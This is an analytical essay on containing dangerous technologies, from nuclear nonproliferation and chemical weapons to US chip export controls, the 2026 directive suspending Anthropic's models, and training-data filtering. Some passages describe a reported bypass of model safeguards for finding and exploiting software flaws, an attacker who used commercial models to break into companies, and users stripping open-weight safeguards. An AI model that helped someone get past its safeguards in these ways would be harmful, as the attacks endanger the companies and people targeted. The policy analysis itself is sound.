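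There is least evidence about people who already have some training. Hong and colleagues accepted only volunteers with no more than two weeks' experience in the relevant techniques. A graduate student in biology already has much of the tacit knowledge those volunteers lacked. AI might help the student more than a beginner, because the student can tell good advice from bad, or less, because the student has less left to learn. Universities train many thousands of these students every year, so AI's effect on them matters more than whether a novice can finish a laboratory course with a chatbot.

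## Where has containment worked, and what did those cases have in common?

Most governments that could have had nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or blinding lasers went without them, and these are the clearest cases of such restraint. Sweden, Japan and Germany had the scientists and the money to build nuclear weapons but have none. A lack of skill has kept some people from using dangerous technologies, but it can't explain the choices of these three countries. A treaty covers each of the three types of weapon, but low demand also held governments back.

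### Forecasts of a nuclear world

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. That is fewer nuclear states than US leaders warned of in the 1960s. In February 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. A month later Kennedy said publicly that there might be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s. By February 1973, only China and Israel of the eight had built a bomb. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. The other four never built any.

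*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed sixty years of nuclear proliferation forecasts and found most far too pessimistic. In 1966 the British analyst Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. After India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to build nuclear explosives. Of those ten, only Pakistan and South Africa built them. North Korea, which was not on the list, also did.

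Early forecasters overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons because they mostly counted those that could and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. They sometimes underestimated how quickly a country would succeed, too. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The alarming forecasts may also have been more accurate than they look, because fear that many countries would get nuclear weapons helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to work together to prevent it.

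### Material, inspections, guarantees and force

Governments could control nuclear weapons by controlling highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which only specialised plants can make. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries also agreed on a list of equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted inspections.

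The inspections had a serious weakness. Under a basic agreement, each country declares which sites and materials the inspectors should check, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then wrote stricter rules, but they apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them. A government can also enrich uranium legally and stop just short of a weapon. Herzog (2025) describes a continuing race between technologies that help states hide nuclear work and those that help others find it.

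Security guarantees reduced the desire for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Such promises work only while allies believe them. *Toward a More Proliferated World* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) warned that allies were losing confidence in the United States and that sanctions, another important deterrent, would become less effective.

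Governments have also used force. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian enrichment plants in 2025. Bombing can destroy a plant, but it can also cause inspectors to lose access. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under military threat. Later that month, Церковный's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (2026) reported that Iran's parliament had registered bills to leave the NPT. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

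### Did the treaty hold states back, or did they not want the bomb?

Asterisk concludes that most states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against nuclear weapons. Some evidence suggests that demand was low before the treaty existed. In 1962 Beaton and John Maddox listed ten countries that could soon build a bomb, and judged that the mood in eight of them was against it. But two of those eight, India and Israel, later built one. West Germany, where they thought the mood favoured nuclear weapons, never did, and it had an American security guarantee.

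So a government's attitude to nuclear weapons in one year did not reliably predict what it would do later. Low demand probably explains most of the restraint, and the treaty, the guarantees and the threat of punishment kept demand from rising. Great Decisions (2026) calls the system a voluntary act of "national self-restriction" that countries accept because they feel safer with it. The scarcity of fissile material mattered most for the few governments that wanted a bomb anyway, because it made their programmes slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

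The success of nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It also limited the number of nuclear states much better than the number of weapons. At the end of the Cold War, the two superpowers had about 57,000 weapons between them.

### The A. Q. Khan network

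The worst failure of supply control began in the 1970s, when the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan set up a network to buy equipment for his country's uranium enrichment programme. He later used it to sell the same technology, first to Iran in 1987 and then to North Korea and Libya. Khan also approached Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample first.

Libya placed the Khan network's largest order, for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges to enrich uranium. The plant needed about a million parts. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, by Albright and Hinderstein, explains that the network divided the work among workshops in several countries, some with weak export rules, and shipped goods through Dubai with false papers about the final buyer. Many suppliers didn't know what they were contributing to. Export controls relied on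 each government to check its own companies, and few officials could see more than a small part of the trade. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, but their governments did little about it.

American intelligence had penetrated Khan's network by 2000. On 4 October 2003, American and Italian authorities had the German-flagged ship *BBC China* stop at Taranto, Italy, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on television early the next year. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* argues that the network was caught because it had overreached. Luck also helped. openDemocracy describes British and American officials arguing over whether to keep watching Khan or stop him, and credits the breakthrough to Muammar Gaddafi,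 who decided for his own reasons to admit what Libya was doing.

Low-quality equipment and a lack of expertise also limited the damage. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), much of the equipment was second-hand, and some was so poor that Khan had to replace it. He found it harder to supply expertise than machinery, and Libya had so few people able to use what it bought that much of the equipment was barely unpacked. Albright and Hinderstein, however, thought Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if it had persisted and nobody had exposed the network.

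Iran got far more out of Khan's help than Libya did. Starting with drawings and samples, its engineers developed at least ten centrifuge models. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium this way without the network. The contrast fits the history of biological weapons programmes, in which the buyer's own skills mattered at least as much as the equipment. Of Khan's three main customers, only North Korea has nuclear weapons, and it made the plutonium for its early tests in its own reactor.

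### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons have no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. Chlorine, which armies used in the First World War, is also a standard chemical for treating water. A 1925 treaty banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them, and several built up huge stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and owning them. Because so many chemicals have peaceful uses, it defines a chemical weapon largely by its intended use, so it allows chlorine for treating water but not for filling bombs.

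The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of these weapons. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013. That August, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed a deal, and Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything. International investigators concluded that government forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate at the UN Security Council. Inspectors can supervise the destruction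 of declared weapons, but they have much more trouble when a government hides some of its weapons and a powerful ally protects it.

Chemical weapons were contained in large part because modern armies had little use for them. Gas depends on the weather, soldiers can wear masks and protective suits, and the superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks in 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. The treaty probably led many other countries to do the same and allowed outsiders to check. It did not stop the Syrian government from using chemical weapons, which were more useful to it than to a modern army because most of the people it was fighting had no protection.

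### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995, and the US military had been developing its own. The Pentagon cancelled its main project as the negotiations were ending. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

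Governments gave up very little by banning blinding lasers. They may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, even though some of these lasers can damage eyes by accident. Armies also have plenty of other weapons for stopping enemy soldiers, and their own troops would be at risk if blinding lasers became common. Demand was therefore low, which made the ban easy to agree on. The ban probably still mattered, because it closed the market while manufacturers were beginning to look for customers and before any army depended on the weapon, though nobody can say how many armies would otherwise have bought one.

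### Technologies that nobody pursued

People tend to forget the weapons that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas tries to correct for this by collecting examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Between 31 and 38 countries considered or started nuclear weapons programmes, and most gave them up. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also abandoned weapons meant to scatter radioactive dust. A longer version of the essay, *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, notes that they did so even though an attempt to ban these weapons by treaty had failed.

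Maas lists about 160 possible cases of restraint, and says that many need much more investigation. The reasons for restraint vary widely. Some projects looked unworkable or too expensive, and rivalry between officials ended others. Maas finds that treaties, public opinion or worries about risk were decisive in only a few cases. Some of his explanations are disputable. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further.

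Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that would have been valuable but that she guesses people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) include nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food. In another, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people think. She lists chemical weapons only as a "maybe", since they might not be useful.

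Her colleagues then used a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then study promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they have investigated: nuclear power, altering the climate to counter global warming, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

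*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) finds that social norms held people back in all three cases, especially when regulators enforced them. Scientists had the most influence while a technology was young. Restrictions on use also slowed development, since manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. American nuclear plants got cheaper this way until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to push costs up.

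Korzekwa mainly questions whether anyone was really tempted. Faster vaccine trials could have saved thousands of lives during the covid pandemic, but most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and the manufacturers might not have earned much more. If so, the restraint is weaker evidence of what a company would give up for the sake of others.

These collections are good evidence that people sometimes choose not to build what they can, but they can't show how often that happens. Grace and Maas went looking for cases of restraint, just as people who list the great general-purpose technologies look for ones that spread. Estimating a rate would require a list of every technology that people seriously considered, including those that left no record.

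### Comparing the cases

The table rates each case on six conditions that might make a technology easier to contain. "Yes" means the condition makes control easier. The ratings are judgements about the item the control is meant to restrict, such as fissile material or encryption products. "Can withdraw" means someone can remove or disable the item after it has spread.

| Case | Scarce physical input | Few suppliers | Visible activity | Low civilian demand | Shared interest among major states | Can withdraw | Result |
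|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Nine states have them |
| Chemical weapons | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Declared stocks destroyed, some use since |
| Blinding lasers | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No known wide use |
| 1990s computers | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Delay, then controls gave way |
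| Encryption | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Delay, then controls gave way |
| Gene synthesis | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Undecided |
| Closed AI models | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Open-weight AI models | No | No | No | No | No | No | Spreading freely |

Containment evidently doesn't require a scarce input, since chemical weapons and blinding lasers don't depend on one. In the three cases where governments have contained a weapon fairly well, the major powers wanted to limit it, few civilians needed the weapon itself, and governments could destroy what they had. Computers and encryption, by contrast, were in everyday use, and nobody could take them back.

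Gene synthesis falls in between. Few customers have a legitimate need for the most dangerous sequences, but there are hundreds of suppliers, and customers can copy the DNA after delivery. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that no AI input is as easy to deny people as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest. Closed models are rated "partly" because their developers need many of these chips. Someone who downloads a finished model needs far fewer.

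### Cases that don't fit

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion. It needs no scarce material, many countries could afford it, and the major powers have no agreement to prevent it. By most of the six conditions, somebody should have tried it on a large scale, but nobody has. Opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.

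A strong norm among scientists may therefore be enough for a while, as it has been with gene-edited children, but it may not last. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo on geoengineering with a paper in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Countries have also been less tempted to try geoengineering than one might expect from the figures, because a country that paid for it would share the benefits with everyone else. That could change if warming became bad enough for one country to act alone.

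The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more serious exception to the pattern. The major powers had agreed to ban these weapons in a 1972 treaty, civilians had no use for them, and governments could destroy their stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections, so being able to see what other countries are doing probably matters more than the table suggests. Soviet leaders may also never have shared the interest in a ban that they claimed to have. If so, outsiders can't reliably judge whether countries share that interest until it is too late.

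### How much a few cases can prove

Only the first five cases in the table have a settled result, with three successes and two failures. Suppose a condition has no effect on success but happens to hold in three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three cases from five, so the condition has a one-in-ten chance of holding in exactly the three successes. With six independent conditions like this, the chance that at least one would match the successes by luck is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 per cent.

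Three conditions in the table separate the successes from the failures: low civilian demand, shared interest and the ability to withdraw the item. If the conditions were independent, three or more would match the outcomes by luck less than 2 per cent of the time. But these three overlap heavily, because governments can more easily agree to ban something, and destroy it, when no civilian needs it. If they are really one condition, the table has only four, and the chance that at least one matches by luck is 34 per cent. The match also depends on counting "partly" as a yes for civilian demand but as a no for shared interest. Anyone choosing the ratings already knows how the cases turned out, which could bias the ratings.

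The nuclear case contains more evidence than a single row suggests, because dozens of governments made their own decisions about the bomb. But most of them did so under the same treaty and the same two superpowers, so their decisions are not dozens of independent tests.

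## Can governments still control AI through chips and access to models?

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to hold back Chinese AI development. In June 2026 it also restricted access to two finished models for 18 days. The chip controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, although smuggling and rented computing have weakened them. They do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from individuals, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

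### Why advanced chips are a choke point

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. The fast memory beside each processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American one. A country that wants to do without these suppliers has to replace them all. Chinese manufacturers make AI chips, but without ASML's best machines they make fewer and slower ones.

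American technology goes into making almost all advanced chips, and the US government uses this to require licences even for chips that foreign companies make abroad. But chips are harder to guard than uranium because Nvidia sells millions of them, most buyers want them for ordinary business, and a customer can use one over the internet without possessing it.

### Four years of changing rules

The US rules of October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that processed just as fast but had slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, stopped counting connection speed, so the new versions needed licences too. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis &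 Rosenberg, BIS also extended its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes.

In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted published weights. In the rule, BIS warned companies that rent out computing power that they might be aiding a violation if they helped certain foreign customers train a closed model covered by the rule.

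Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on Chinese companies' access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to send advanced chips to China | Tighter |
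| October 2023 | Covered Nvidia's modified chips and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | Would have been tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the rule | No new limits |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that the 2023 rule on foreign subsidiaries still applied | Unchanged |
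| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that do a lot of computing for Chinese companies | Tighter |

Until January 2026, the default was to refuse licences for the H200. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new policy had strict conditions, including proof that American customers had enough chips and safeguards against remote use by others. Quartz (2026) reported that the confirmation in May followed doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, explains that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force even while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Some exporters had evidently either misunderstood this or hoped that others would misunderstand it.

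### Renting chips instead of buying them

For three years, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre. BIS (2026) said its November rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number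 of bits each operation handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, shows how much that allows. DeepSeek reported training it in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's modified chips, which match the H100's processing speed. On 760 chips, the same training would take about five months, and a model that needed ten times as much computing would take more than four years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model like the best open ones of 2024, but it would struggle to train a much larger one.

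The rule also counts the total computing power available to Chinese customers across linked data centres, which avoids the weakness that clusters exposed in the 1990s computer controls. A customer might still rent from several unconnected data centres or hide behind a company registered elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving the listed countries must identify their end users. It also reports that exporters face new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted.

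Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are open to dispute. The AI Diffusion Rule had identified the problem of rented computing 22 months before the new rule took effect. Much of the delay came from one administration discarding another's work, as also happened with DNA screening.

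### Are the controls slowing Chinese companies?

The best evidence that the controls are working comes from people inside the industry. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the project said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The controls may also have affected the rental market, since Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

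Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also reports that American AI companies are putting pressure on Chinese developers by making distillation harder while the U.S. government restricts chips. These are mostly forecasts, and the sources for the Moonshot and Z.ai stories are anonymous. The effects of the two pressures are also hard to separate. One of those sources blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, which are not export controls.

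Chinese developers can partly make up for scarce chips by using them more efficiently. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

Smugglers also get chips past the controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 68 clusters like the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. The Singapore company Megaspeed, which rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, is under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American officials began investigating it in 2024, two years before the government closed the rental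 loophole. According to ABC News, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive a week before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

The best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, which critics cite as evidence against the controls. But no one knows how far they would trail without the controls, and Chinese developers might have been level or ahead. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in 2026 because it lacked computers, which suggests that the shortage is real even when it does not show in test scores. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so the US should combine a few targeted restrictions with investment of its own. That seems right, and it is roughly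 what happened with supercomputers.

### Slowing a state and stopping an individual

China's government and its largest companies need many chips because they want to train leading models and serve them to hundreds of millions of people. A criminal who wants to use a finished model needs very few. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so it can run on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The November limit is about 95 times as high as one such server and applies only to customers from certain countries, so it doesn't cover somebody in Europe who rents one server for an afternoon.

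Chip controls can still affect individuals indirectly, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. Suppose that each new Moonshot model is 64 days behind the closed leaders at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, that the leaders improve steadily, and that nobody else publishes a better open-weight model. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release. If chip controls stretched the time between releases from six months to a year, the average lag would rise from about five months to about eight. Everyone waiting for a free copy, including attackers, would wait about three months longer.

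This benefit would disappear if another developer gave away similar models. An American company could do so without breaking any export rule, because the US government restricts the chips that Chinese companies use but not the models that American companies give away.

### Early attempts to limit access to models

Developers have tried to limit access to finished models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following nine months. In August, before OpenAI released the largest version, two recent computer science graduates released their own reproduction of it, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2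 turned out to be fairly harmless, so this case is poor evidence of whether staged release would contain a dangerous model.

A limited release can easily fail when the recipients get the model's weights. Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of its limited release in early 2023. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing them. By July, Meta was offering the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone. Companies that restrict powerful models now generally keep the weights and let selected customers use the model over the internet.

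### From Mythos Preview to the June directive

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure important software, because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes how Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used it to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Open-weight models took about half a year to come close to Mythos Preview in hacking tests, so the restriction gave defenders a short advantage.

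Some companies with early access warned the government that the model could endanger critical infrastructure. Officials disagreed about what to do. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do. On 2 June the White House instead issued an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

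On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and launched the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States much like sending it to that person's country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

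On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a government request to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and the company began to restore access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to add software that blocked more cybersecurity requests, to give the government access to future models before release, and to share information about misuse, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. At first the new software also diverted some ordinary programming work to an older model.

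### Three accounts of the same 18 days

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The government did not publish its evidence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that another American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them.

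Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. As the company understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, known ones. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had produced no general way past the safeguards, though it expected that somebody would eventually find one. It argued that if a narrow weakness were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear, public procedures.

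Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders cannot check either account without the evidence. But defenders and attackers both make requests to find and repair flaws in code, so the two accounts may describe the same demonstration accurately and differ over what it meant.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*" asks why the government singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a link to an earlier dispute, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while other companies offered similar capabilities. The quick reversal fits that explanation, but it also fits the official one, that Anthropic fixed the problem to the government's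 satisfaction. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry more about the precedent. A developer that finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model may hesitate to report it if the likely result is a sudden ban.

The government sent the directive in a letter, and within hours nobody could use either model. So a government can have a closed model withdrawn if it has authority over the developer. But hundreds of millions of customers lost a product because of what a few of them might do with it.

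### Is using a hosted model an export?

When a foreign customer uses a closed model, only questions and answers cross the border, so it is unclear whether the developer has exported anything. Mayer Brown points out that the US Commerce Department had long held that this was not an export. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that giving a foreign customer remote access to software was not an export if the customer did not receive the underlying code or technology.

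The June letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce place temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support for using the second power, but Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners. Export law also defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

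The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote access. Opponents of the directive can cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power in June, since Congress would otherwise have little need to grant it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The government removed the immediate reason for the lawsuit when it withdrew the directive, as it had in Bernstein's case when it relaxed the encryption rules.

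The November rule mostly avoids this question by requiring a licence for a data centre's chips, which are clearly goods, and making the licence depend on who uses them remotely.

### Why none of this reaches published weights

Export licences control who can be sent a model's weights, so they are no use once anyone can download them. American export rules also generally exempt information that is already public. The June directive could stop people from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic had not published the weights, so every request went through the company.

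A ban on the newest models may do little to stop attackers like the one Uren (2026) describes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The man was not very skilled, and investigators traced him to Addis Ababa because he had edited his own CV on the computer he was attacking from. He still broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, whose safeguards flagged ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. The June directive covered neither model, and Uren thinks the man could now do the same with a free model on his own machine. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That goes too far for the most advanced capabilities, which still take months to reach open models, but it is probably true of the routine hacking in this case.

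The US government could instead put pressure on companies that host Chinese models for others. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions a possibility, and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions would make the models less convenient for ordinary businesses but would have little effect on someone with a private copy.

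Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right choke points. A control has to act either before publication or on something that a user still needs afterwards, and few of the available options do much against individuals:

| Point of control | Whom it mainly slows | Usual way around it |
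|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | States and their chip industries | Older equipment, domestic designs |
| Selling or renting chips in bulk | Large foreign developers | Smuggling, resellers, separate data centres |
| Access to closed models | Individuals, and developers who copy the answers | False identities, resold accounts, other models |
| Security of unpublished weights | States and criminal groups | Theft, leaks |
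| Hosting of published models | Businesses that want convenience | A private copy |

Controlling access to chips in bulk is the strongest of these options for anyone worried about open-weight models, because a developer has to train a model before publishing it. Such controls work slowly and affect every model a company trains, including harmless ones.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

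Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a developer may try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing certain documents from the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well as the others on general tests. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The researchers then trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of the kind of text they had removed. Those models still knew less about the subject than the unfiltered ones, whereas users can often undo ordinary safeguards with a small fraction of that effort.

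A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it in a question, so filtering protects less when a model can search the internet. The models in the experiment were also very small by 2026 standards, and a larger model may be better at inferring what its developer removed. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of the danger in biology comes from specialised facts, while hacking overlaps with ordinary programming.

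For example, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in November 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October report by The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That is a worthwhile reduction, since the model failed twice as many tasks as it would have otherwise. But its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent, so the filtered model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. It was also about level with Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

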